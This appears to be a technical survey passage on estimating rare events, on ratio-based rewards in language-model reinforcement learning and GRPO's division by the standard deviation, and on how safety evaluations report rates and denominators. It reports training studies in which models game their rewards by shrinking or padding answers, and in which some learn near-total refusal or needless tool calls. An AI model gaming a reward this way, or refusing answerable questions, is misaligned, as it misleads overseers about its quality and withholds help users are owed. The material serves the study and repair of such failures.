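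*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion over a whole distribution of inputs. It uses splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones by setting a series of thresholds leading up to the event. If a tenth of inputs pass the first of five thresholds, and a tenth of those remaining pass each later one, the probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. At each threshold, the algorithm discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies, so the denominator of every factor stays large enough for a usable estimate.

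Their version varies the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the text. It samples them from a fitted approximation to the real distribution, so errors in that approximation bias the result. The experiments used models with one, two or four layers, and the event was the model ranking a particular token first. This setup is very different from sabotage by a frontier agent, but it let the researchers compare the estimates with known probabilities.

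### Scoring an estimate of zero

When the true probability is known, researchers can score each method by how far its estimates are from the truth. Many methods return exactly zero for very rare events because they never find an input that triggers one, and then the usual scores break down. Write *q* for the true probability and *p* for the estimate. The Itakura-Saito loss, which earlier work used, is

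$$\frac{q}{p} - \ln\frac{q}{p} - 1,$$

so an estimate of zero puts a zero in the denominator. The squared difference of the logarithms is infinite as well. Ordinary squared error stays finite, but it barely notices relative errors when every probability is tiny.

Earlier researchers got round this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody has those in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead change the loss, adding a small constant ε:

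$$\text{loss} = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The loss is smallest when the estimate equals the true probability, so a method can't improve its score by deliberately estimating too high or too low. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. When α is above 1.5, an estimate ten times too low is penalized more than one ten times too high, and when α is below 1.5, the reverse is true. With α = 2 and no added constant, this is the Itakura-Saito loss. The table shows the scores for a true probability of 1 in 100,000, with α = 2 and ε set to a hundredth of that probability.

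| Estimate | Squared error, relative to that of zero | Itakura-Saito loss | Loss with ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Infinite | 95.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.81 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Under squared error, an estimate of zero scores far better than one that is ten times too high, so squared error would be a poor guide for a safety audit. Under the new loss, the zero estimate scores worse, and the penalty stays finite.

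The size of the penalty still depends on the choice of ε, though. At α = 2, the penalty for an estimate of zero is roughly *q*/ε, so making ε ten times smaller makes the penalty about ten times larger. If ε is 10⁻¹² for a whole set of events, the penalty is about 1,000 when the true probability *q* is 1 in a billion and about 10 million when it is 1 in 100,000. A few zero estimates could then determine a method's average score, so readers need to know how many there were.

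The choice of penalty also changed which method performed best. When high and low estimates were penalised roughly equally, the splitting method beat the strongest alternative on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The alternative tends to overestimate, so it could perform better than the splitting method under losses that penalise underestimates heavily.

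## Training experiments with ratios as rewards

Developers also use ratios as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model generates responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If the score is a ratio, the model can raise it by improving the numerator or by changing which cases enter the denominator.

Most of the evidence comes from training for factual accuracy. Researchers split a long answer into separate claims, check each claim against documents, and reward the share that the documents support. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 100%, while an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%, even though it gives the reader eight times as many supported claims.

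Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. If *S* of *T* claims are correct and the model adds one that is true with probability *q*, the expected reward becomes (*S* + *q*)/(*T* + 1), which is higher than *S*/*T* only if *q* is higher than *S*/*T*. If eight of ten claims are correct, adding one that is 75% likely to be true lowers the expected reward. The safest way to score high is therefore to state only the claim the model is surest of. The model can also pad the answer, since adding ten trivially true statements would raise the score from 80% to 90%, or 18 out of 20.

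### The gradient of a conditional reward

The incentive is similar when the reward is an average over eligible cases, such as accuracy on the questions a model attempts. Write *R* for the reward of a response, *A* for the event that the response is eligible, and 1_A for a quantity that equals 1 if it is eligible and 0 otherwise. The conditional reward is

$$E[R\mid A] = \frac{E[\mathbf{1}_A R]}{P(A)}.$$

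Training changes the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient, ∇, which shows how the reward responds to each parameter. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard rule that the gradient of an expected reward *E*[*R*] is *E*[*R* ∇log π], where π is the probability the model gives to the response. The same rule applies to the numerator and the denominator here:

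$$\nabla E[\mathbf{1}_A R] = E[\mathbf{1}_A R\,\nabla\log\pi], \qquad \nabla P(A) = E[\mathbf{1}_A \nabla\log\pi].$$

The quotient rule then gives

$$\nabla E[R\mid A] = \frac{1}{P(A)}\,E\bigl[\mathbf{1}_A\,(R - E[R\mid A])\,\nabla\log\pi\bigr].$$

Ineligible responses have no weight of their own. Eligible ones become more likely if they score above the eligible average and less likely if they score below it. Suppose a model attempts every question, half of them easy (90% correct) and half hard (50% correct), so its average is 70%. A correct answer has a weight of +0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. The average weight is +0.2 on easy questions and −0.2 on hard ones, so training discourages attempts at hard questions even though the model gets half of them right. Once it declines all the hard questions, its average is 90%, and attempts at an easy question that it gets right 85% of the time now have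 a negative average weight.

The gradient also becomes noisier as eligible cases become rarer. With *N* sampled responses, and μ for *E*[*R* | *A*], the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{E\bigl[(R-\mu)^2\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2 \mid A\bigr]}{P(A)} - \lVert\nabla E[R\mid A]\rVert^2\right).$$

The variance grows roughly in proportion to 1/P(*A*), because squaring the factor 1/P(*A*) gives 1/P(*A*)², but only a share P(*A*) of the samples contribute. If P(*A*) falls from 50% to 1% and eligible responses otherwise look the same, the variance grows about fiftyfold and the standard error about sevenfold. At 1%, a batch of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no eligible case. The trainer also has to estimate P(*A*) and μ, usually from the same batch, which adds more noise and some bias.

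These results follow from the formula alone. The experiments below compute a separate ratio for each response, so they test the incentive to change the denominator but not the growth in variance.

### Training on the share of correct claims

The clearest case of shrinkage comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained Qwen2.5-14B with several combinations of rewards in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. One reward was the average truthfulness of the claims in an answer, as estimated by another model. Others used a checklist of about 11 verified facts per question, and rewarded the model for covering those facts and for not contradicting them. Every trained version also had small rewards for general quality and correct format, and a penalty for excessive length.

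The table shows precision and recall@32 on the LongWiki benchmark. Precision here is the share of claims that are correct, and recall@32 is the number of correct claims divided by 32, capped at 100%. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on LongFact, another set of questions that call for long answers.

| Factual reward | Precision | Recall@32 | Win rate |
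|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Average truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, credited correct claims fell from about 21 per answer to about 12. But recall rose slightly on LongFact and on a third benchmark, where precision improved as well, so the drop depends on the questions.

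In another experiment, Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of the model and rewarded only factual precision. Precision on LongWiki rose from 53.2% to 64.7% while recall@32 fell from 50.3% to 47.2%. When they added the number of claims to the reward, recall rose to 61.6% and precision was 56.8%.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report both shrinkage and padding. They first sampled ten answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Average precision over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

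$$\frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+S) + \mu\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to a reference answer}],$$

where λ and μ here are weights for detail and relevance. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Ratio only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
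| Ratio and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Ratio and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding the ratio alone did not make these answers less detailed. The added 1 favours longer answers, but only slightly once an answer has dozens of claims, so it probably doesn't explain much of the increase. The low win rate suggests that the model padded its answers with safe facts. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% with little loss of precision.

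In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained a model with this reward. Precision rose by only 1.1 and 2.8 points on two benchmarks, and the number of correct claims fell on both. They used about a tenth of the original training steps, so their results are weak evidence about the full method. They again found padding, since 36% of the model's biographies contained correct claims that didn't address the request.

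### All-or-nothing rewards and abstention

A reward without a fraction can also favour short answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.9 for an answer with one claim and 0.35 for an answer with ten. The expected share of correct claims is 90% for both answers, so the binary reward gives a stronger incentive to be brief than a ratio would.

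The model trained with the all-or-nothing reward still kept most of its correct content. On biographies, Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per answer to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. A reward for the share of supported claims also reduced errors, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 under the all-or-nothing reward.

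The all-or-nothing reward needed a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's outputs move away from the original model's. In one comparison, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers with a penalty weight of 0.001, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this.

With the same reward, the model learned to say "I don't know" on short factual questions, which also earned 1. On the PopQA test, it abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The reported rates imply that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions while wrong ones fell from 71% to 27%, so most of the abstentions replaced errors.

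An increase in accuracy on attempted questions can also hide a much worse result. KnowRL, another training method, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. Amatya and colleagues tested the model that its developers had released on 500 questions from SimpleQA:

| | Before KnowRL training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Attempted | 449 | 35 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
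| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

The reported accuracy nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The Wilson interval for 2 correct answers in 35 attempts is about 2% to 19%, so the data don't establish that accuracy on attempted questions improved. The reward explains the refusals, because an attempt with probability *p* of being correct gets an average reward of 3*p* − 1, which is less than the +1 for declining whenever *p* is below two thirds.

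Answers sometimes shrink because of a part of the training other than the reward. Biographies fell from an average of 274 words to 3 with a method called FAITH, but Amatya and colleagues found that fine-tuning on short answers had already caused this drop before reinforcement learning began. On a second benchmark, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when the researchers left those answers out. These two figures imply that only about 32 of the 248 answers contained any claim.

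### F1@K

An early repair came from the 2024 LongFact study by Wei and colleagues. Nobody can list every fact that a good long answer should contain, so ordinary recall has no usable denominator. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) explains, they instead chose a number *K* of correct claims that a user would want, and gave credit for correct claims up to that number. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this limited recall:

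$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

If there are no correct claims, the score is zero. With *K* = 32, one correct claim out of one scores 0.06 and eight out of ten score 0.38, so the more informative answer wins. For answers with at most *K* correct claims, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{T+K}.$$

F1@K therefore works like *S*/(*T* + 1), but with a much larger constant added to the denominator. It also encourages guessing more. If eight of an answer's ten claims are correct, adding another claim raises the expected score as long as that claim has more than an 8/42 (19%) chance of being true. Beyond *K* correct claims, only precision matters, so the original incentive returns.

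The choice of *K* is somewhat arbitrary. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets it to the median number of claims in all the models' answers on a given topic, so adding another model to the comparison can change a model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models moved F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

They also tested a released model trained with FactAlign, a method that uses F1@100 to decide which answers to encourage. Its answers had almost as many claims as the original model's (45.2 against 46.0), with more correct ones (32.4 against 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 against 14.7). When they did the training themselves, the score fell by 2.6 points, but they left out part of the original training data. The released model's results at least show that training with F1@K can improve precision while barely reducing the number of claims.

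### Division by the group's standard deviation

A denominator can also vanish inside the training algorithm, whatever the reward is. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The formula subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the overall scale of the differences between rewards cancels out. In a group of eight, one reward of 0.81 among seven of 0.80 gives the same advantages as one reward of 1 among seven zeros.

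| Rewards | Top reward minus mean | Standard deviation | Advantage | Advantage with 0.05 added to the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and seven of 0 | 0.875 | 0.331 | 2.65 | 2.30 |
| 0.81 and seven of 0.80 | 0.00875 | 0.0033 | 2.65 | 0.16 |

If all eight responses are equally good and the 0.01 difference is judge noise, the model learns from that noise as strongly as from a real success. When all eight rewards are equal, the advantage is 0/0, and Li and colleagues set it to zero.

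*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. If the standard deviation within a group is 0.3 for true quality and 0.01 for noise, noise accounts for about 0.1% of the variance of the advantages. If true quality doesn't vary, noise accounts for all of the variance, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the noise up to the usual size of the advantages. In the paper's experiments with a noisy, finely graded reward, dropping the division improved both the quality and the diversity of responses. With a sparse, noise-free reward, it made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the gradient's error, which is inversely proportional to the variance of a prompt's rewards.

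Liu, Chen and colleagues instead criticise the division because it gives more weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, which the original objective does not do. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate of *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so dividing by it gives a question with a 1% success rate about five times the weight of one with a 50% rate.

They also object to GRPO's division by response length. A wrong answer that is twice as long receives half the penalty per token (a word or piece of a word), so the model can dilute the penalty by writing longer answers. Their version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the length. In mathematics training, it made wrong answers much shorter while preserving accuracy. The experiment changed both divisions at once, so it can't isolate the effect of dividing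 by the standard deviation.

*AlphaBet* (2026) isolates that effect in a model trained to forecast events, using scoring rules that reward a forecaster most, on average, for stating its true probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and its scores worsened, but it picked the most likely outcome about as accurately as before. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training should settle when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. In groups of four, the division moved the calculated point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a nine-billion-parameter model ended training at 0.695.

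Small auxiliary rewards can also have a much stronger effect than the developer intended. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents received a small extra reward for predicting what would happen next. When every attempt at a task failed, only this extra reward differed between attempts, so dividing by the group's standard deviation cancelled its coefficient. Training collapsed at each of three coefficients spanning a tenfold range, with final results of 1%, 0% and 1%.

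Rewards for refusing can have the same problem. *KARL* (2026) points out that in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever their reward is higher than the reward for an error. For one abstention among seven errors with reward 0, the formula gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65 whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found that a refusal reward of 0.05 led to 99.9% refusals in GRPO training from scratch. Dividing by the standard deviation may well have accelerated this, but the experiment did not compare training with and without that step.

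### The case for keeping the division

With exact rewards of 0 and 1, the extra weight on rare successes can be useful. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a known result that, in large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the success rate *p*. The derivative of this function is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), the weight that GRPO's division produces. Statisticians use the same function to make the noise in an observed proportion roughly equal at every true rate. On this scale, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, so a model keeps learning from tasks it rarely solves.

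Removing the division can also leave a weak reward with too little effect on training. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. After ordinary GRPO, 76.33% of outputs had the correct format and accuracy was 30.18%, averaged over five runs. Without the division, no outputs had the correct format, and average accuracy was slightly lower, at 29.26%. The paper's GDPO method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, reached 80.66% correct format and 32.81% accuracy.

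Removing the division sometimes makes little difference. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on school mathematics. Dropping both divisions changed accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as the runs themselves differed. Division seems to do more harm when scores are noisy and finely graded than when they are exact.

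None of these comparisons used a safety judge's scores as the reward. The formula could still pose a risk in safety training, because a model that handles a prompt well will give eight similar responses with similar scores. With a yes-or-no judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, about 8% of groups of eight safe responses will contain a false flag. If only one response in the group is flagged, it gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −0.875 without the division. For finely graded scores that differ by a hundredth, the amplification is about a hundred times larger. Experiments are needed to determine whether such errors average out over a long training run or push the model towards the judge's quirks.

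### Comparing the remedies

The table applies the main remedies to the two answers from the start of the section. Adding a claim to the ten-claim answer raises its expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds the value in the fourth column. The pooled reward is calculated assuming that the other answers in the batch contain 500 correct claims out of 1,000.

| Reward | 1 correct of 1 | 8 correct of 10 | Further claim pays above | Evidence from training |
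|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain share, *S*/*T* | 1.00 | 0.80 | 80% | Fewer correct claims on some benchmarks |
| Constant of 1 below the line, *S*/(*T* + 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 73% | More correct claims, but less relevant answers |
| F1@32 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 19% | Similar length and fewer errors in one released model (with *K* = 100) |
| Fixed denominator, *S*/32 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0% | Excessive tool calls under a similar reward |
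| Additive penalty, correct minus wrong | 1 | 6 | 50% | Near-total refusal under some related rewards |
| Minimum of five claims, then *S*/*T* | 0 | 0.80 | 80% | None |
| Pooled share over the batch | 0.5005 | 0.5030 | 50% | None |

All the remedies rank the ten-claim answer higher, but they differ in how much guessing they encourage. A fixed denominator cannot vanish, and it suits cases where the required content is known, as with a checklist. But by itself it does not penalise anything unnecessary. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) rewarded a chemistry agent for the share of required tool calls it made. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed on average, and in 97% of episodes it used up its allowance without answering. With rewards that also counted precision, the agent averaged about three calls.

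*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim et al., 2026) found the same problem with answers graded against a list of desired points. Models trained only to cover the list wrote long answers with unnecessary or false content, and on a medical test they beat the original model only 10.6% of the time. Adding a reward for necessary and correct content raised this to 68.0%. In safety training, a fixed denominator has the opposite weakness. If the reward is one minus the fraction of all requests that get harmful answers, a model that refuses everything earns a perfect score, so the training set must also include harmless requests and penalize the model for refusing them.

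Additive penalties have no denominator, and they make the trade-off explicit. If a correct claim earns 1 and a wrong one loses *c*, making a claim raises the expected reward when its probability of being true exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), regardless of what else the answer contains. The developer has to choose *c*, and a poor choice can dominate training. In four of the KnowRL runs by Amatya and colleagues, refusals reached 97% to 100%, while a run with supervised training first and a lower learning rate stayed near 0.2%. The same reward can therefore produce very different behaviour, depending on the model's starting point and learning rate.

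Requiring a minimum number of claims prevents one-claim answers from scoring highest, but five correct claims out of five still score higher than eight out of ten, so the reward favors stopping at the minimum. The model also has to pad its answer when a question needs only one fact. The equivalent for GRPO is to skip groups whose rewards differ by less than some threshold, which removes the most amplified noise but also any small, real improvements. None of the experiments isolated a minimum count, so these effects are inferred from the formulas.

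Adding a constant to the denominator has a smoother effect, but the size of the constant matters. When the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a constant of 1 still scores three correct claims out of three (0.75) above eight out of ten (0.73), and a large constant penalises answers that are short because the question is simple. In GRPO, *SAPD* (2026) shows that adding a constant η to the standard deviation still allows the division to amplify differences by a factor approaching 1/η. The software in the experiments with prediction rewards used a constant of one millionth, which prevents division by zero but has almost no effect when the standard deviation is 0.003. A constant of 0.05 reduces the advantage of the 0.81 response from 2.65 to 0.16, though it would also suppress a real difference of that size. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) reports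 fewer sudden spikes in the gradient with a method that includes a lower bound on the scale.

Pooling over a batch makes the denominator larger and steadier. A new claim must then beat the batch's share instead of its own answer's share. This standard rises as the model improves, as it does for the conditional reward, so a pooled ratio can still push the model towards saying less. Pooling also makes the reward for an answer depend on which other questions are in the batch.

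In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would avoid dividing by the near-zero standard deviation of a group with almost identical scores. If the batch standard deviation is 0.3, the response that scored 0.81 has an advantage of about 0.03. But prompts whose scores vary widely then dominate the update, and a single unusual reward can have more influence in a large pool. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* calculates that the largest possible advantage is 1.5 in a pool of four and about 14 in a pool of 200.

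## Surveys of reporting practice and official guidance

Readers can spot a vanishing denominator only if a report gives the number of cases behind each rate, or at least an uncertainty interval. Three reviews of published evaluations suggest that intervals are uncommon and documentation is limited. None measures how often denominators appear in safety papers or in system cards, the reports developers publish with new models.

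### What the reviews found

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 16.0% of 445 benchmark papers "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Several papers repeat this as only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reporting any statistics, which is roughly Arawjo's wording. The original finding is narrower, because a plain average is also a statistic.

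Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445. For each paper, one reviewer described the statistical methods in free text, a second sorted the description into a short list of categories, and the first checked the result.

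Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, chosen at random. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, where 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. The 16% figure is therefore good evidence that few papers quantify uncertainty, but the exact share could be several points higher or lower.

The figure is also not specific to safety evaluations. Only 8.1% of the papers, about 36, were about alignment, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions, the finding doesn't mean all the differences reported without uncertainty estimates are noise.

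The same review also found that about 80% of the papers gave separate scores for subsets of their tasks, a result that is arguably more relevant to small denominators. Many papers therefore report scores for smaller groups without showing how much less certain those scores are.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reviews the datasets used in jailbreak research. Common sets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only part of a set, with as few as 40 prompts in one case. Many papers document their choice of subset poorly or not at all. If half of 40 attacks succeed, the Wilson interval is 35% to 65%, and restricting the count to eligible cases can leave even fewer attacks to count. Beyer and colleagues also write that safety papers rarely give intervals, which is their judgment of the literature rather than a count.

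They also ran one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several reasonable choices of prompt template, numerical precision and token filter, and the attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. An interval computed from one of these setups accounts for chance variation in the prompts but not for the choice of setup.

The largest audit is *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum response length. The median benchmark had about three of the 28 documentation fields checked (10.7%). The collection method probably explains part of that gap, since only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplied many of the fields.

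The same audit flags results from different organisations that differ by more than 5%, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold ignores sampling variance. If a model's true rate is 50%, two tests with 40 independent prompts each will differ by more than five percentage points about 58% of the time. Without the counts, readers cannot tell whether such a difference comes from sampling variance or a real disagreement.

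### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide for evaluators, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

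*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of Princeton University researchers, reviews the draft's reporting practices. The draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. It also suggests they consider publishing results for individual test items, which would let readers recompute a rate with any denominator. The draft focuses on capabilities but notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. Arawjo points out that such guidelines call for confidence intervals without recommending a method for small samples.

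NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, is about what an interval refers to. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. Miller's breakdown of the variance, from the section on simulations, shows the difference. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each,

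$$\text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{generalised}} = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{nK}.$$

Suppose a benchmark has ten weapons prompts, and a model always answers three of them harmfully and never answers the other seven harmfully. After 100 runs of each prompt, the rate of harmful answers on this benchmark is 30% with almost no uncertainty. The estimate for weapons prompts in general still rests on 3 of 10 prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give an interval of about 27% to 33%, which is far too narrow for the general claim.

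Safety testers usually want the general claim, because real attackers write their own prompts. But even the general claim matches real attacks imperfectly, because attackers search for prompts that work rather than drawing them at random from a population like the benchmark's.

The report also recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty together with each model's ability. In a simple version,

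$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i,$$

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that model *j* succeeds on question *i*, *a*ⱼ is the model's ability and *d*ᵢ is the question's difficulty. The difficulties follow a common bell-shaped distribution, so each estimate draws on the other questions, as in shrinkage. In tests with 22 models and three benchmarks, these models often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, at the cost of more assumptions.

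They also show whether an evaluator needs new questions or more runs. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, results varied more between questions, so adding new questions would reduce the uncertainty most. On questions about logical fallacies, answers to the same question varied more, so repeated runs are more useful.

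In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. It asks for standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals and, where possible, a power analysis to choose the number of test items. It also calls it best practice to preregister, which means settling methods and aims before collecting data.

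The document suggests that evaluators adjust their prompts and settings on one part of the data and report results from another, typically 20% to 30% of the items. This can shrink denominators. With 100 harmful prompts, 20 to 30 are left for the reported result, and if the model answers a tenth of those, the harm rate among answered prompts has a denominator of two or three. According to the document, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the sets matters more.

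### Safety rates without specific guidance

The network's document excludes the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards (including refusal tests), and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes agentic evaluations, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. Most of the rates in the earlier sections therefore fall outside its scope.

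| Rate | Why it falls outside | Open question about the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Safeguard test | Do goals that the attack never reached count? |
| Refusal rate | Safeguard test | Which prompts are harmful, and is an empty response a refusal? |
| Rate of sabotage or deception | Propensity evaluation | Do runs count if the model refused the task? |
| Attack success among completed tasks | Agentic evaluation | What happens to crashed runs? |
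| Precision and recall in real traffic | Not an automated test of a model | What should a report show if there were no alarms? |

The general advice to report an interval still applies to all of these rates. But an evaluator can follow it and calculate a correct Wilson interval around a rate whose denominator excludes most of the failures.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a newer, broader draft, which sets out a four-stage method for designing assessments of any kind of AI system. Comments on the draft closed in October 2026. Because the framework is so general, it leaves the choice of denominator to whoever designs the test.

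### Counting rules in a Chinese safety benchmark

The Chinese-language benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in September 2026 shows that evaluators can answer such questions in a few sentences. Four models each responded to 9,415 risky queries. The reference labels mark 30,116 responses as safe, 7,079 as unsafe and 465 as disputed because the reviewers couldn't settle on an answer.

The paper defines the unsafe rate as unsafe responses divided by the total of safe and unsafe responses, excluding disputed cases, and the refusal rate as refusals divided by all responses. The three empty responses count as safe because they gave no harmful help, but they count as refusals only if they match the benchmark's list of refusal phrases.

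Because the paper prints the counts, readers can check how much the exclusion of disputed cases matters. Over all responses, the unsafe rate is 19.0% without them. It would be 18.8% if every disputed response were safe and 20.0% if every one were unsafe. But 215 of the disputed responses come from a single type of attack, which asks the model to write its answer in code:

| Treatment of disputed responses | Unsafe rate, all queries | Unsafe rate, answers in code |
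|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Leave out | 19.0% | 9.7% |
| Count as unsafe | 20.0% | 18.7% |

For that attack, the choice of rule can double the rate.

The benchmark also tests seven automated judges, and the paper reports the number of usable verdicts for each, which ranges from 34,449 to 35,043. One judge, Qwen3Guard, can itself return a verdict of "disputed", and the paper gives its results with those verdicts counted as safe and as unsafe. Counting them as unsafe raises the share of unsafe responses it catches from 45.4% to 60.2% and its false positive rate from 6.8% to 14.9%.

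One of Yang and colleagues' measures has a numerator that can include disputed responses and a denominator that excludes them, so it could in principle exceed 100%. They explain this and call the measure an index instead of a rate, though using the same cases in both would have been better. The results tables also lack confidence intervals. For example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's unsafe rate of 0.93% on plain queries has a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 2.2%.

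### A reporting procedure

No single source gives a full procedure for rates with small denominators. The steps below are based on the guidance and on the problems described in earlier sections.

1. Fix the prompts and the eligibility rule before the test. The rule should define a refusal, a completed task and an error. Testers can't know which responses will meet it, but if they choose the rule after seeing the results, they can pick the version that makes a model look best.
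2. Print the counts beside each percentage, as *SkillSafetyBench* does. "2 of 4" warns readers in a way that "50%" doesn't, and it lets them calculate other rates.
3. Give an interval and name the method. Bean and colleagues allow that intervals may sometimes be too expensive to compute. That can be true if they require many extra runs, but a Wilson interval needs only the two counts. Clustered prompts need a method that accounts for the clusters.
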